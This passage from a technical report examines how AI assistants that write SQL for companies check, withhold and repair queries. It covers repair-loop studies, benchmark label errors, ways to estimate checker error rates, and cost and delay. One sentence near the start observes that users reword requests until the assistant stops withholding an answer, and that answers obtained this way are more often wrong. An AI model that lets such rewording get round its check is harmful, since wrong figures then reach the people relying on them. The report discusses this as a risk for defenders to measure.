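All of these guarantees depend on new requests resembling the old ones. In 16 tests, Kotte set a cut-off on one dataset and used it on another where the model's error rate was above the target. With the cut-off applied, the error rate was still above the target in 14 of them. Adjusting the cut-off after each answer did not help in those tests, although it did when the data changed gradually. A monitor given feedback on whether each answer was right correctly certified none of the 16, but few companies can label every answer.

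The cut-off for withholding an answer needs to be rechecked against a fresh sample of labeled queries after someone renames a column, a new department starts using the assistant, or the company replaces the model behind it. The same applies when users change how they ask in response to the assistant. For example, they may reword a request until the assistant stops withholding the answer, and requests that get through this way are more likely than usual to have wrong answers.

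## Sending a rejected query back for repair

Withholding an answer leaves the user with nothing, so many assistants first give the generator another try. A typical repair loop works like this:

1. The checker rejects a query.
2. The assistant returns the query to the generator, along with the request, the schema and whatever the checker found wrong.
3. The generator writes a new version.
4. The checker examines the new version. If that fails too, the loop repeats up to a fixed limit, after which the assistant withholds the answer.

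The simplest repair loops handle only queries that fail to run. *Reflect-SQL* (2026) describes one that feeds the database's error message back to the model until the query is valid or the attempts run out. But Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *ErrorLLM* that only about 3% of GPT-4o's wrong queries on BIRD caused an execution error.

### Why "it returned €280" is not enough

If the assistant sends Query A back with its result, the generator receives only the information that the query ran and returned €280. Neither fact points to a problem with the join. If the assistant insists in the prompt that there is a bug, the generator may well change something else.

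A failed test is much more useful. Suppose the assistant reports that the query returned €200 for a single €100 order with two order lines. That is €100 for each line, so the obvious repair is to remove the join to `order_lines`.

*Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) found a similar contrast in a small case study. A model revised its own program for ten rounds until it settled on a version that was still wrong. On one task, specific error feedback then improved the program, while generic feedback made the model change a lot of code without improving it.

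*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that even a specific test may show the symptom of a fault without its cause. The generator could keep the join and write `SUM(DISTINCT orders.total)`, which adds each different amount only once. This version passes the test and returns the correct €180 on the shop's data. But if two European customers each place a €50 order in March, it counts only one of the orders. The assistant should also test a repair on data the generator has not seen, including two orders with the same total.

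Tian and Zhang warn that errors can accumulate when a model writes the tests that guide a repair. If a test wrongly expects €200 for the order with two lines, the generator can pass it by turning a correct query into Query A.

### *Talk Less, Verify More*

Sun and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback inside the same loop. CodeLlama-7B wrote the code. The loop ran for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the best candidate scored above 0.99 or the score had not improved for three rounds. There were three versions:

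- In the baseline, GPT-3.5-turbo judged the candidates, and its feedback guided the next revision.
- In Q*, GPT-3.5-turbo scored each candidate by reverse translation. The score was the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the two questions had the same meaning, and the best candidates went back to CodeLlama for correction.
- In Feedback+, the assistant ran the code and gave CodeLlama the result or error message.

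The test sets were Spider, BIRD and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solved by writing Python.

| Measure | Baseline | Q* | Feedback+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Spider | 44.3% | 46.0% | 46.5% |
| Accuracy on BIRD | 10.3% | 12.3% | 15.0% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 29% | 22% | 41% |
| Total time for Spider | 29 hours | 13.5 hours | 18.5 hours |

Sun and colleagues say Q* lost on GSM8K because it compares overall meaning, while a mathematics problem needs every step to be right. They also tested the comparison step separately, on 600 pairs of questions made from Spider. Many pairs differed in a single detail, such as ascending or descending order. GPT-3.5-turbo judged 93.5% of the pairs correctly, so they concluded that the translation is the weak part of Q*. That is plausible, but the pairs were database questions, so the test doesn't show that the comparison works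 equally well for mathematics.

The gains on Spider are small enough that they could be chance. On 400 questions, Feedback+ got about nine more right than the baseline, or 2.2 percentage points, while the standard error of each accuracy figure is about 2.5 points. The paper gives no confidence intervals. It also states that the BIRD sample had 400 questions, but the percentages don't fit that number, though they do fit 31, 37 and 45 correct answers out of 300. Only the GSM8K differences are clearly too large to be chance.

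Q* takes about two minutes per Spider question instead of more than four because its loops finish in fewer rounds. A current generator would need fewer rounds anyway. CodeLlama-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo are old models, and Patel and colleagues found that newer agents get more right while taking fewer steps to verify and recover.

The study is also hard to apply to an assistant whose main danger is a plausible wrong number. It measures how many final answers were correct, not how many wrong answers the loop stopped or how many correct candidates it made wrong. All three versions filtered out code that did not run before processing it further, so it is unclear how much of Feedback+'s gain came from error messages.

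### Repair with and without outside feedback

A model can also review its own query without new information, but this usually achieves little. In Richardson's test, one round of self-review raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy only from 45.1% to 46.8%.

Hong and colleagues compared several repair methods on GPT-4o's queries for BIRD's 1,534 development questions. The original accuracy was 55.9%. Plain self-correction lowered it to 55.0%, while feedback from running the queries raised it to 56.7%. Self-correction with a more carefully worded prompt raised it to 58.2% without any outside feedback.

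Butler, Kozodoi and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that no type of feedback was clearly best. Seven models from Amazon and Anthropic answered questions about five Spider databases, then revised their answers with either no feedback, a verdict from a model judge, or the result of running the query. Averaged over the seven models, every combination of feedback and number of rounds scored between 70% and 73%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 67% after one round of execution feedback and 73% after three, but with a judge it fell from 71% to 67%. Execution feedback unsurprisingly helped little on average, because the result mostly shows that the query ran.

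Feedback is most reliable when the query has crashed. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) repaired only queries that failed to run and gained 1.2 to 3.7 points on BIRD across ten configurations. This repair can't break a correct query, because every query it changes has already failed.

Repair can replace an error message with a wrong result. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, it reduced the number of crashing queries from 116 to 24 and raised accuracy by 1.7 points, or about 26 questions. If both figures describe the same run, 92 more queries ran, but about 66 of them returned a wrong result. Execution-guided decoding had the same side effect.

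Another option is to discard the rejected code and ask again from the original request. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, compared this with repair on 378 short Python tasks. Three small Qwen models had up to eight retries after a failed first attempt. These are the shares of tasks solved:

| What the model saw on each retry | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original task | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
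| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Its failed program and the failed test | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, after first explaining the failure | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The two smaller models did best when they were not shown their failed program. Verma attributes this to anchoring. Models that were shown their old program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. Showing the failed program did almost no harm with the 7B model, whose failed programs were presumably closer to correct, so it may do none with a current large model.

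The details of the failed test made no measurable difference in this experiment. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), another study of small code models, concludes instead that the useful signal in feedback is a failed test, not another look at the code. Both studies use models far weaker than those in a current assistant. Still, any claim that a repair loop works should rest on a comparison with the same number of fresh attempts. Feedback appeared to raise the 1.5B model's accuracy by 12 points over no retries, but fresh attempts raised it by 18.

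### How repair breaks correct queries

A checker's false alarms matter more once they trigger a rewrite. Hong and colleagues observe that models told to correct a query tend to change it even if it was right. They express the net effect on accuracy as

(wrong queries flagged × share fixed − correct queries flagged × share broken) / all queries

The carefully worded self-correction prompt flagged 205 wrong queries and fixed 162 (79%) of them. Judging by its precision, it also flagged 126 correct ones. The net gain was only 36 questions, so it must have broken essentially all 126. This happens because the method flags and rewrites queries in a single step.

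The researchers' own system, ErrorLLM, uses a separate seven-billion-parameter model that they trained to recognize 12 kinds of error. It found 516 of GPT-4o's 677 wrong queries and raised accuracy to 66.2%. By the same arithmetic, it fixed 278 queries and broke about 119 of the 128 correct ones it flagged. Better detection allowed it to fix many more queries without many more false alarms, but the rewriting step was no less likely to break a correct query.

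These losses grow as the generator improves. The prompt that had slightly helped GPT-4o lowered the accuracy of OpenSearch-SQL, a stronger text-to-SQL system, from 71.4% to 61.3%. ErrorLLM raised OpenSearch-SQL's accuracy by less than a point.

Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, give a simple condition for when another revision does more harm than good. Write *a* for the share of answers that are already correct, *g* for the share of wrong ones that a revision fixes, and *b* for the share of correct ones that it breaks. Revising every answer changes accuracy by

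(1 − *a*)*g* − *a* × *b*

This is negative when *a* is greater than *g* / (*g* + *b*), which can be called the break-even accuracy.

In *MIRA*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the counts needed to calculate this for their own repair system and four others. All five received the same 1,785 queries, 1,130 correct and 655 wrong, from three text-to-SQL systems.

| Repair system | Wrong queries fixed | Correct queries broken | Break-even accuracy |
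|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA | 261 | 18 | 96% |
| MAGIC | 247 | 80 | 84% |
| SHARE | 228 | 117 | 77% |
| SQLFixAgent | 114 | 62 | 76% |
| TK-Boost (adapted) | 239 | 178 | 70% |

If these rates held for an assistant that is right 95% of the time, four of the five systems would lower its accuracy, and MIRA would raise it by about half a percentage point. But the rates vary between datasets. On ScienceBenchmark, a set of questions about scientific databases, SHARE and SQLFixAgent lowered accuracy even though only half of the original queries were correct.

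MIRA breaks so few queries because it rewrites a query only when it finds evidence of a specific, known fault. It needs past mistakes on the same database and their confirmed corrections. It splits each correction into separate repairs, such as "count each customer once" and "include only active customers". For a new query, it looks up similar repairs and checks, partly by querying the database, whether the same fault is present. If the rewritten query fails to run or returns the same result as before, MIRA keeps the original.

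On 371 of the queries, the full system fixed 42 and broke 3. When Liu and colleagues replaced the check for evidence with a model that chose repairs by similarity, the system fixed 40 and broke 14. The check hardly changed how many queries the system fixed, but it prevented most of the breakage. A company that records its analysts' corrections already has the data this approach needs.

An assistant that repairs only rejected queries does not change the correct ones that its checker accepts. But under Alrashed and colleagues' strict rule, more than half of the rejected queries were correct. A repair could break one of these, and if the broken version then passed the check, the user would see a wrong answer instead of no answer.

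### Checking each new version afresh

A repair can remove the reported fault and introduce another. *Post-SQLFix* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where a user asks for the district of the account linked to order 33333. The query needs a join to the accounts table. The model adds it but drops the condition on the order number, so the new query runs and returns a district for every account. A repair loop that stops once the error message disappears would accept this query.

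Their system compares the structure of the old and new queries and accepts a repair only if it meets three conditions:

- The new query breaks fewer of the system's rules than the old one.
- No fault that an earlier round fixed has come back.
- The repair has changed only the parts of the query that the fault called for.

In the example, the missing condition violates the last rule, so the model has to try again. If it runs out of attempts, the system keeps the last accepted version. Guo and colleagues report that this resolved 77.8% of the execution errors that ordinary error-message repair had left, in less than half as many rounds. They state that a query can pass these rules without answering the request. If a filter finds no rows, the system may also apply it to a different column that does have matches. This is riskier because it could turn a correct empty result into a wrong answer.

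Gao and colleagues measured how often models lose a correct version when they have to keep revising. Qwen2.5-7B tried to repair 30 faulty Python functions, five times each, receiving up-to-date test results after every round. The share of correct programs was 82.0% after one revision, 67.3% after two and 69.3% after three. By the third revision, 16% of the runs had produced a correct program and then lost it. The loop should therefore stop at the first version that passes and keep it.

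The test results must also come from the version being repaired. In another experiment, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model received a correct program with a failure report from an earlier, wrong version. It broke the program in 34 of 135 attempts, compared with 4 of 135 when the report was current. In one task, the function encrypts text by shifting each letter. An earlier repair had corrected the shift from 12 to 4, but when the 7B model was given the old report, it changed the shift back to 12 in all five runs.

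It is unsafe to stop repairs as soon as the model marks a program as finished. When Gao and colleagues replayed the 7B model's repairs under different stopping rules, 29.5% of the programs marked as finished were wrong. Also requiring programs to pass the available tests reduced this share to 2.4%. The share of runs that ended with a correct, accepted program rose from 70% to 78%, because repairs no longer stopped too early. But those tests came from a benchmark, and tests that a model generates for a live request would be less reliable.

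Most of the benefit comes early. *LitE-SQL* (2025) gained the most on BIRD from the first correction, and about half of the improvement in Verma's experiment came within two retries. Keeping the retry limit low also reduces the risk of accepting a wrong query, because each new version is another chance for one to get past the checker. Alrashed and colleagues' strict rule lets through 36% of wrong queries. If a generator made three unsuccessful repairs and each had that chance independently, at least one would pass 74% of the time. Repairs of the same query are usually similar, so the real figure should be lower, but a false acceptance rate measured on single queries will still understate the risk in a loop.

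### ACTS-SQL

Most repair loops improve one query step by step, so a wrong assumption in the first round can persist through all the others. Huang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ACTS-SQL*, describe a system that can go back and try another interpretation. A model plans the repair as a tree, using five tools:

- one lists possible meanings of unclear terms
- one shows sample values from a column
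- one runs any query the model wants to try
- one splits a query with syntax errors into small pieces and finds the faulty ones
- one writes the corrected query and runs it

In the paper's example, a user asks for the three products with the highest monthly sales in each category. The original query totals sales for the whole year. A step-by-step repair keeps changing details of that query, while ACTS-SQL creates a separate branch for each meaning of "monthly sales". When the yearly version gives inconsistent results, ACTS-SQL returns to the branching point and calculates sales month by month. This works only if the data can rule out the wrong meaning, which it can't for €180 and €160.

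Huang and colleagues tested the system on BIRD-Critic, a benchmark built from SQL problems reported by real users. They compared the system mainly with XiYan-SQL, a model trained specifically for text-to-SQL. The table also shows the results when they allowed only a single path or removed some of the tools.

| Test set | XiYan-SQL | ACTS-SQL | Single path only | Without running queries or viewing columns | Without listing meanings |
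|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed set, PostgreSQL | 49.3% | 58.7% | 45.8% | 39.8% | 43.9% |
| Mixed set, MySQL | 45.9% | 64.3% | 36.9% | 32.7% | 27.4% |
| Mixed set, SQL Server | 43.9% | 53.1% | 38.9% | 29.9% | 31.3% |
| Mixed set, Oracle | 28.6% | 33.7% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 25.7% |
| Separate PostgreSQL set | 44.5% | 45.9% | 36.6% | 37.9% | 38.5% |

The paper's headline gain of 9.4 points over the best earlier system is the difference in the first row. On the separate PostgreSQL set the gain was only 1.3 points, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on the test. The losses from removing parts of the system are more consistent. Without access to the data, the system did about as well as GPT-5 when simply asked to correct the query, which suggests that the tree is of little use unless the model can test its branches.

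ByteDance, where several of the researchers work, also uses ACTS-SQL in a service for searching computer logs. On real requests from that service, ACTS-SQL raised GPT-5's accuracy from 36.8% to 53.6%, but the average time per request rose from 6 seconds to 219. A single model acting as critic reached 47.4% in 27 seconds, achieving most of the improvement in about an eighth of the time. With DeepSeek-R1 as the underlying model, ACTS-SQL raised accuracy by only about one point.

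Neither test measures how often ACTS-SQL breaks a correct query. BIRD-Critic contains only faulty queries. The log requests included queries that were right at the first attempt, but Huang and colleagues report only the accuracy before and after repair, which gives the net change and not the separate numbers of queries it fixed and any it broke.

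## Measuring how reliable a checker is

Measuring how often a checker is wrong requires first deciding which queries are correct. Most studies use execution accuracy, which can accept incorrect queries and reject correct ones, so a published error rate depends on the labels as well as on the checker.

### How a label goes wrong

One BIRD question asks how many cities there are in Orange County, Virginia. The reference query counts rows, although it should count distinct city names. Alrashed and colleagues point out that both methods give the same number for Orange County, where each city has one row. In Loudoun County, 16 cities take up 36 rows, so counting rows would return 36. If a generator makes the same mistake on the Orange County question, its query is marked correct, and a checker that catches the mistake is recorded as making a false rejection.

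The opposite happens with a KaggleDBQA question about the acres burned in North Carolina in 2006. The reference query filters for "NY" instead of "NC", so it returns the figure for New York. A correct query doesn't match it and counts as wrong, so a checker that accepts the correct query is recorded as making a false acceptance.

Liu and colleagues' study of risk certificates measured how often testing on a single database misses an error. They made small changes to reference queries from the Spider benchmark, such as dropping a condition or reversing a comparison, and kept 832 altered queries that gave a different result from the original on at least one of several test databases. On the benchmark's own database, 7% of these still gave the same result as the original.

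Exact matching can also reject an answer just because its form differs from the reference. Venkat and Anjali found that it marked only 54.2% of GPT-5.1's answers to BIRD questions as correct. It rejected answers that gave a name instead of an identifier, or 0.83 instead of 83%. They instead had GPT-5.4 label the answers by comparing them with the reference, allowing some differences of this kind.

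Faulty references can even make a better checker look worse. Suppose a share *d* of the reference queries are faulty, and the checker rejects a share *r* of the sound ones and a share *t* of the faulty ones. A researcher who treats every reference as correct will measure a false rejection rate of

(1 − *d*)*r* + *dt*

If *d* is 20% and *r* is 5%, a checker that catches half of the faulty references appears to block 14% of correct queries, and one that catches 80% appears to block 20%.

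### Errors in BIRD and Spider 2.0

Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited 498 BIRD questions and the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow that had public reference queries. The audit had three stages:

1. An AI agent based on OpenAI's o3 examined each question and its reference query. It ran its own queries on the database to test one suspicion at a time, then wrote a report.
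2. Two of the researchers independently checked every example that the agent had flagged. All four members of the team discussed the cases on which the two disagreed.
3. The researchers looked for the same kinds of error in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also added errors from an earlier audit by people at the company Arcwise.

An audit found errors in 263 of the BIRD examples (52.8%) and 76 of the Spider 2.0 examples (62.8%). The Spider 2.0 team updated its reference queries after the audit, so the 62.8% figure applies to an older version.

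In both benchmarks, about 58% of the faulty examples involved a misunderstanding of the data or the schema. Four of the Spider 2.0 reference queries repeated rows by joining tables or flattening a list, much as Query A does. Other errors came from missing background knowledge. One BIRD question asks about enrollment in grades 1 to 12, but its reference query uses a column that includes kindergarten. A Spider 2.0 query passes latitude and longitude to a function in the wrong order.

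The researchers counted an example as faulty if its question was ambiguous or its logic would fail on other data, even if the reference result was right, so these rates are not the share of queries that the benchmarks mislabel. Their second experiment comes closer to measuring that share. They took 100 random BIRD questions, corrected 48 of them, and ran 16 text-to-SQL systems on both versions. On average, 16.4 of a system's 100 verdicts changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong, about a quarter in total. Some of these verdicts changed because a reworded question led the system to write a different query.

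The corrections also changed the systems' ranking. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. The rank correlation between the two orders was only 0.32, where 1 would mean no change and 0 no relationship. With 100 questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of four to five percentage points, so some systems with similar scores may have swapped places by chance, but a 19-point rise is much harder to explain by chance. Correcting only the reference turned 12 CHESS answers from wrong to right, and in five of those cases the annotator had counted repeated values that should count once.

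The agent seems useful for finding possible errors but not for deciding whether they are real. The researchers confirmed errors in 228 of the 274 BIRD examples it flagged. The average cost was $0.44 per example examined. *SALUS* (2026) describes another automated audit that compares each reference query with the one several AI agents agree on. It looks for recurring mistakes, such as date ranges that are off by one day. A person still has to review the results, because the agents may all make a mistake that the human annotator avoided.

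### The references that synthetic execution rejected

Alrashed and colleagues began to doubt their labels when synthetic execution rejected 1,067 reference queries. They divided these queries into six groups, by benchmark and by whether the check had also rejected the generator's query for the same question, and examined 15 from each group.

| What the check did with the generated query | References rejected | Examined | Judged faulty |
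|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted it | 358 | 45 | 43 |
| Rejected it too | 709 | 45 | 20 |

They judged 63 of the 90 sampled references faulty. Weighting the sample by group size gives an estimate of about 674 faulty references among all 1,067 rejected ones, or 63%. About 19 of the 63 faulty references in the sample involved ambiguous questions, where a checker could reasonably accept or reject the reference.

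After adjusting for these faults, Alrashed and colleagues lower their estimate of synthetic execution's false rejection rate from 16.9% to 4.2% (99% interval 1.8% to 8.6%). Their estimate of its false acceptance rate falls from 59.5% to 41.2% (32.5% to 49.8%).

The actual false rejection rate may be somewhat higher than 4.2%. If 63% of the apparent false rejections were justified, the rest would amount to about 7% of the correct queries, which is still within the interval. The false acceptance rate may also be higher than estimated, because the researchers reclassified queries whose references they judged faulty, and a faulty reference doesn't guarantee that the generated query is right.

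Even so, the adjustment could change a company's decision about whether to use synthetic execution. With a generator that is right 95% of the time, the original rates make synthetic execution worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about eight times as much harm as a right answer does good. With the adjusted rates, it is worthwhile if a wrong answer does 1.4 times as much harm, or 2.3 times if the false rejection rate is 7%.

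The audit gives less support to the claim in the paper's abstract that over two-thirds of "generator failures" come from flawed labels. The researchers sampled reference queries that one checker had rejected. Some of those aren't generator failures, because the generator matched the reference, and the sample misses the many failures where the checker accepted the reference. To test the claim, someone would need to take a random sample of the generated queries that the benchmark marked wrong and judge both the query and the reference.

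### A 10% limit checked by experts

Liu and colleagues set a 10% limit with conformal risk control. Whether an assistant keeps to it also depends on the source of the answer labels. They used the benchmark's labels, the judgments of two SQL experts, and a stricter automatic test.

To pass the stricter test, a query must return the same result as the reference query on the benchmark's database and on 24 to 59 others with the same schema. This catches many coincidental matches, but it still relies on the reference.

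The experts saw the question, the schema and the generated query, but not the reference, the assistant's confidence or any automatic label. They had to run each query instead of just reading it. They judged 1,028 different answers and agreed on whether an answer was right in 97.9% of cases. The table shows the share of questions that got a wrong answer from each of two text-to-SQL models, with withheld answers counted as harmless.

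| Who decides what is wrong | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's database | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| The stricter automatic test | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| Two SQL experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

The stricter test came closer to the experts' assessment of Kwai-32B, but it was too harsh on that model and too lenient on XiYan-32B. The experts found errors in 15% to 18% of the answers that passed it and in only about 37% of those that failed. On individual answers, it matched the experts' judgments slightly less often than the single-database test did. Adding more databases can't fix a wrong reference answer or an ambiguous question.

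In a separate audit, two other experts examined the references. From their verdicts, Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the 508 references are defective (95% interval 12.2% to 22.8%). For example, one task is to find the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference searches for the name in lower case, but the database stores it with capitals. The search therefore finds nothing, and an assistant that returns the correct number is marked wrong.

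The experts' verdicts can be disputed, and they cover only two models on one benchmark. But the two experts agreed with each other far more often than either automatic test agreed with them. A company that wants to limit wrong answers to 10% should therefore have people label at least some of its data.

### Judging a score with the test that built it

Liu and colleagues also found a problem with scores based on agreement. Suppose an assistant writes the revenue query eight times, and four attempts contain Query A's faulty join. If every European order in March has only one line, all eight return the same total and the agreement score is 100%. If the queries are then judged by their results on the same database, the four faulty ones also count as correct, so the inflated score seems accurate.

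To measure this effect, the researchers calculated four agreement scores for each of four models, once from results on the benchmark's database and once from those on the full set of databases. They then evaluated both versions of each score against both sets of labels.

In all 16 combinations of score and model, each version had a higher AUROC with labels from the databases used to build it. The advantage was 1.5 to 10.4 points for the version built on the benchmark's database and 1.1 to 7.3 points for the other version. Scores based on the model's own probabilities, which don't use query results, showed no such reversal.

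A score built on more databases might still be better, because it separates queries that one database cannot. The experts' labels provided an independent test. On the questions where the experts agreed, the version built on more databases led by 8.3 points for XiYan-32B and 9.2 for Kwai-32B under the stricter labels. Under the experts' labels, it led by 1.5 points for XiYan-32B (95% interval −1.2 to 4.3) and 7.0 for Kwai-32B (2.2 to 11.7), so most of the apparent improvement remained only for Kwai-32B.

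The same caution applies to other checks. If the same model judges the answers and labels the test set, its misreadings will count as successes. Invented databases used for a check shouldn't also be used to grade that check.

### Testing a checker on a company's own requests

Published rates also depend on the database and the generator. Hou, Pei and colleagues, in *NL2SQLBench*, compared ten text-to-SQL methods, all using DeepSeek-V3. OpenSearch-SQL led on BIRD with 68%, ahead of TA-SQL with 60%. On ScienceBenchmark, TA-SQL led with 60% and OpenSearch-SQL scored 56%. They recommend testing on the database and with the model that the company intends to use. For a checker, such a test could go as follows:

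1. Fix the checker's settings and cut-off, and write down which error rates would be acceptable.
2. Draw real requests at random from the assistant's log, including some whose queries the checker accepted and some whose queries it rejected.
3. Have two people who know SQL and the company's data label each query separately, without seeing the checker's verdict.
4. Have a third person settle disagreements, but keep ambiguous requests in a category of their own.
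5. Calculate the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate, with a margin of error for each.

The first step prevents the company from adjusting the checker until it does well on the test. Venkat and Anjali took this step when they revised the confidence score in their company's product. They developed the new rule on BIRD, then fixed the rule, its thresholds and their hypotheses before generating any Spider answers. The original score withheld 49.0% of the correct Spider answers, and the new rule withheld 8.8%. The designers had set the original weights by judgment and never measured how many correct answers the product would withhold.

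The log has to include rejected queries, even though users never saw their results. It is sensible to sample accepted and rejected queries separately, because a purely random sample may contain very few rejections. The results must then be scaled back to the full log. Suppose the checker accepted 9,000 queries last quarter and rejected 1,000, and the experts label 200 of each:

| Checker's verdict | In the log | Labeled | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in the log | Estimated correct in the log |
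|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9,000 | 200 | 8 | 360 | 8,640 |
| Rejected | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 300 | 700 |

The estimated false acceptance rate is 360 / 660, or 55%, and the false rejection rate is 700 / 9,340, or 7.5%. Simply pooling the 400 labeled queries would give a false acceptance rate of 12% and a false rejection rate of 42%, making the checker look strict when it is lenient. Labeling only rejected queries would give no estimate of the false acceptance rate.

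The experts need the company's metric definitions, or they have to guess whether revenue includes refunds. They should also run the queries, as Liu and colleagues required, because some faults are easier to see in the result. In one example from that paper, a reference query sorts fuel economy figures stored as text, so it names the wrong car as the most economical.

One labeler is not enough. Lee labeled QueryProof's test tasks alone, then relabeled 50 of them after a delay and gave 46 the same label. This shows that the labels were fairly stable, but someone who misunderstands a definition will probably do so both times, while a second expert may not.

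A model can help decide which examples people should examine first. In the audit of reference queries, the experts judged 55% of the queries that an AI reviewer had flagged to be defective, compared with 20% of those it had examined but not flagged. They confirmed defects in 91% of the queries that the reviewer had flagged in two separate passes without marking them as borderline. The sample still needs to include some unflagged examples, because the reviewer misses some defects.

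Planted errors are also useful for testing a specific check. For example, a company can add Query A's join to a correct query to see whether its grain check works. The result won't show how many of the generator's real errors the checker catches, because those may be of a different kind.

### How many examples are enough

QueryProof's checks rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct. The true false rejection rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no rejections in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of

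*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For 140 cases the limit is 2.1%. The limit is roughly 3 / *n* for *n* cases without an error, so it takes about 300 such cases to bring it down to 1%.

When there are some errors, the Wilson interval gives a reasonable range. For an observed rate *q* in *n* cases, the 95% interval is

[*q* + *z*² / (2*n*) ± *z* √( *q*(1 − *q*) / *n* + *z*² / (4*n*²) )] / (1 + *z*² / *n*), with *z* = 1.96

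In QueryProof's validation set, 8 of the 24 answers that passed the checks were wrong. The observed rate is 33%, but the interval runs from 18% to 53%. (This is the error rate among accepted answers, not the false acceptance rate.)

| Observed errors | Observed rate | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 140 | 0% | Up to 2.1% |
| 0 of 300 | 0% | Up to 1.0% |
| 8 of 24 | 33% | 18% to 53% |
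| 80 of 240 | 33% | 28% to 40% |

The false acceptance rate is usually the harder of the two to measure, because only wrong queries count towards it. If the generator is right 95% of the time, a random sample of 400 requests contains about 20 wrong queries. If the checker accepts 8 of those, the estimate is 40%, with an interval from 22% to 61%. Narrowing this to between 31% and 50% takes about 100 wrong queries, or 2,000 labeled requests.

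Sampling more of the rejected queries has limited benefit, because the uncertainty in the false acceptance rate comes mainly from estimating how many wrong queries the checker accepted. In the example with 10,000 logged queries, the experts found 8 errors among 200 accepted queries, which gives an interval of 2.0% to 7.7% for the error rate among accepted queries. Even with the estimate for rejected queries held fixed, the false acceptance rate could be anywhere from 38% to 70%. Labeling more accepted queries would narrow this range, especially if the experts sample more heavily from groups where errors are common and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

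All these intervals assume the cases are independent. Twenty versions of the same monthly revenue request provide much less information than twenty unrelated requests. QueryProof's test queries come from families of similar questions, so the real uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

### When to test again

A new generator makes different mistakes, so measuring the checker's false acceptance rate requires a fresh sample of that generator's queries. Running an updated checker on the old correct queries can still show whether the update has caused new false rejections, as long as the schema and the definitions have not changed.

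After a schema change, someone should check that the stored queries still run and use the right columns. A changed definition is easier to miss because the old queries still run. If finance starts subtracting refunds, the query that correctly returned €180 is now wrong, and so is its label.

*Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) tests this situation. After the business definitions changed, 56 of 64 queries carried over from the old version no longer followed them. The full test, which also included newly written queries, had 144 cases where a query broke the current definition. In 63 of them, the query still returned the right result on the current data, so comparing results on that data caught only 81. Tests designed around the definitions' requirements caught 137. A company that changes a definition should add test data on which the old and new versions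 give different results, such as a March order with a refund.

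## Cost, delay and use in companies

Every check adds model calls, waiting time or database charges. Alrashed and colleagues ran their three checks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and measured the calls, time and tokens used. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and AI developers charge by the token.

| Check | Model calls | Average time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 1 | 8 seconds | about 1,300 |
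| Reverse translation | 2 | 41 seconds | 9,800 to 22,800 |
| Synthetic execution | 2 | 51 seconds | 16,900 to 24,900 |

The higher token counts are for prompts that include worked examples. Without them, the three checks together use about 28,000 tokens per request.

The May 2026 prices in *Are These Modules Worth Their Cost?* (2026) give a rough idea of what the three checks would cost. GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Alrashed and colleagues don't report tokens read and written separately, so at those prices the checks would cost somewhere between 7 and 42 cents per request. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash they would cost less than a cent, but a cheaper model may be a worse checker.

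At GPT-5.4's prices, checking 1,000 requests costs $70 to $420. If the generator is right 73% of the time, the strict rule stops about 170 wrong answers, at 40 cents to $2.50 each. If it is right 95% of the time and the checks keep the same error rates, stopping each one costs $2 to $13, which is still cheap compared with a wrong revenue figure in a budget.

Comparing several attempts can cost more than making one. Dönder, Hommel and colleagues (2025) report in *Cheaper, Better, Faster, Stronger* that some text-to-SQL methods cost up to $0.46 per query, with over a hundred model calls. Their method, which describes the schema to the model in several ways and compares the resulting queries, reached similar accuracy on the BIRD benchmark for $0.039 per query.

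### How long the user waits

Delay is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Someone who asks a quick question in a chat may not want to wait another minute and a half for the answer. The wait depends on how the assistant arranges the checks. These estimates use the measured times and the error rates from the combined checks, with a generator that is right 73% of the time:

| Arrangement | Average added delay |
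|---|---|
| All three checks, one after another | 101 seconds |
| Critique, reverse translation, synthetic execution, stopping at the first rejection | 85 seconds |
| Critique, synthetic execution, reverse translation, stopping at the first rejection | 82 seconds |
| All three at the same time | at least 51 seconds |
| Critique for every request, then the other two together for one request in ten | about 13 seconds |

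Stopping at the first rejection saves little time because most queries pass every check. Running the checks in parallel saves more time, but it uses compute on every check even when the first would have rejected the query.

Synthetic execution is slower than reverse translation, yet running it second gives a slightly shorter average. Reverse translation rejects only about 14% of the queries that critique has accepted, while synthetic execution rejects about 25%. The best check to run next is the one with the lowest value of

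time taken / share of the remaining queries it rejects

Reverse translation takes about 300 seconds per rejection, and synthetic execution takes 207. These figures measure only speed, so a check should not run first just because it rejects many correct queries.

### Cheap rules first

A sensible order for most assistants would be:

1. Check the columns, permissions, joins and grain with fixed rules, before running anything.
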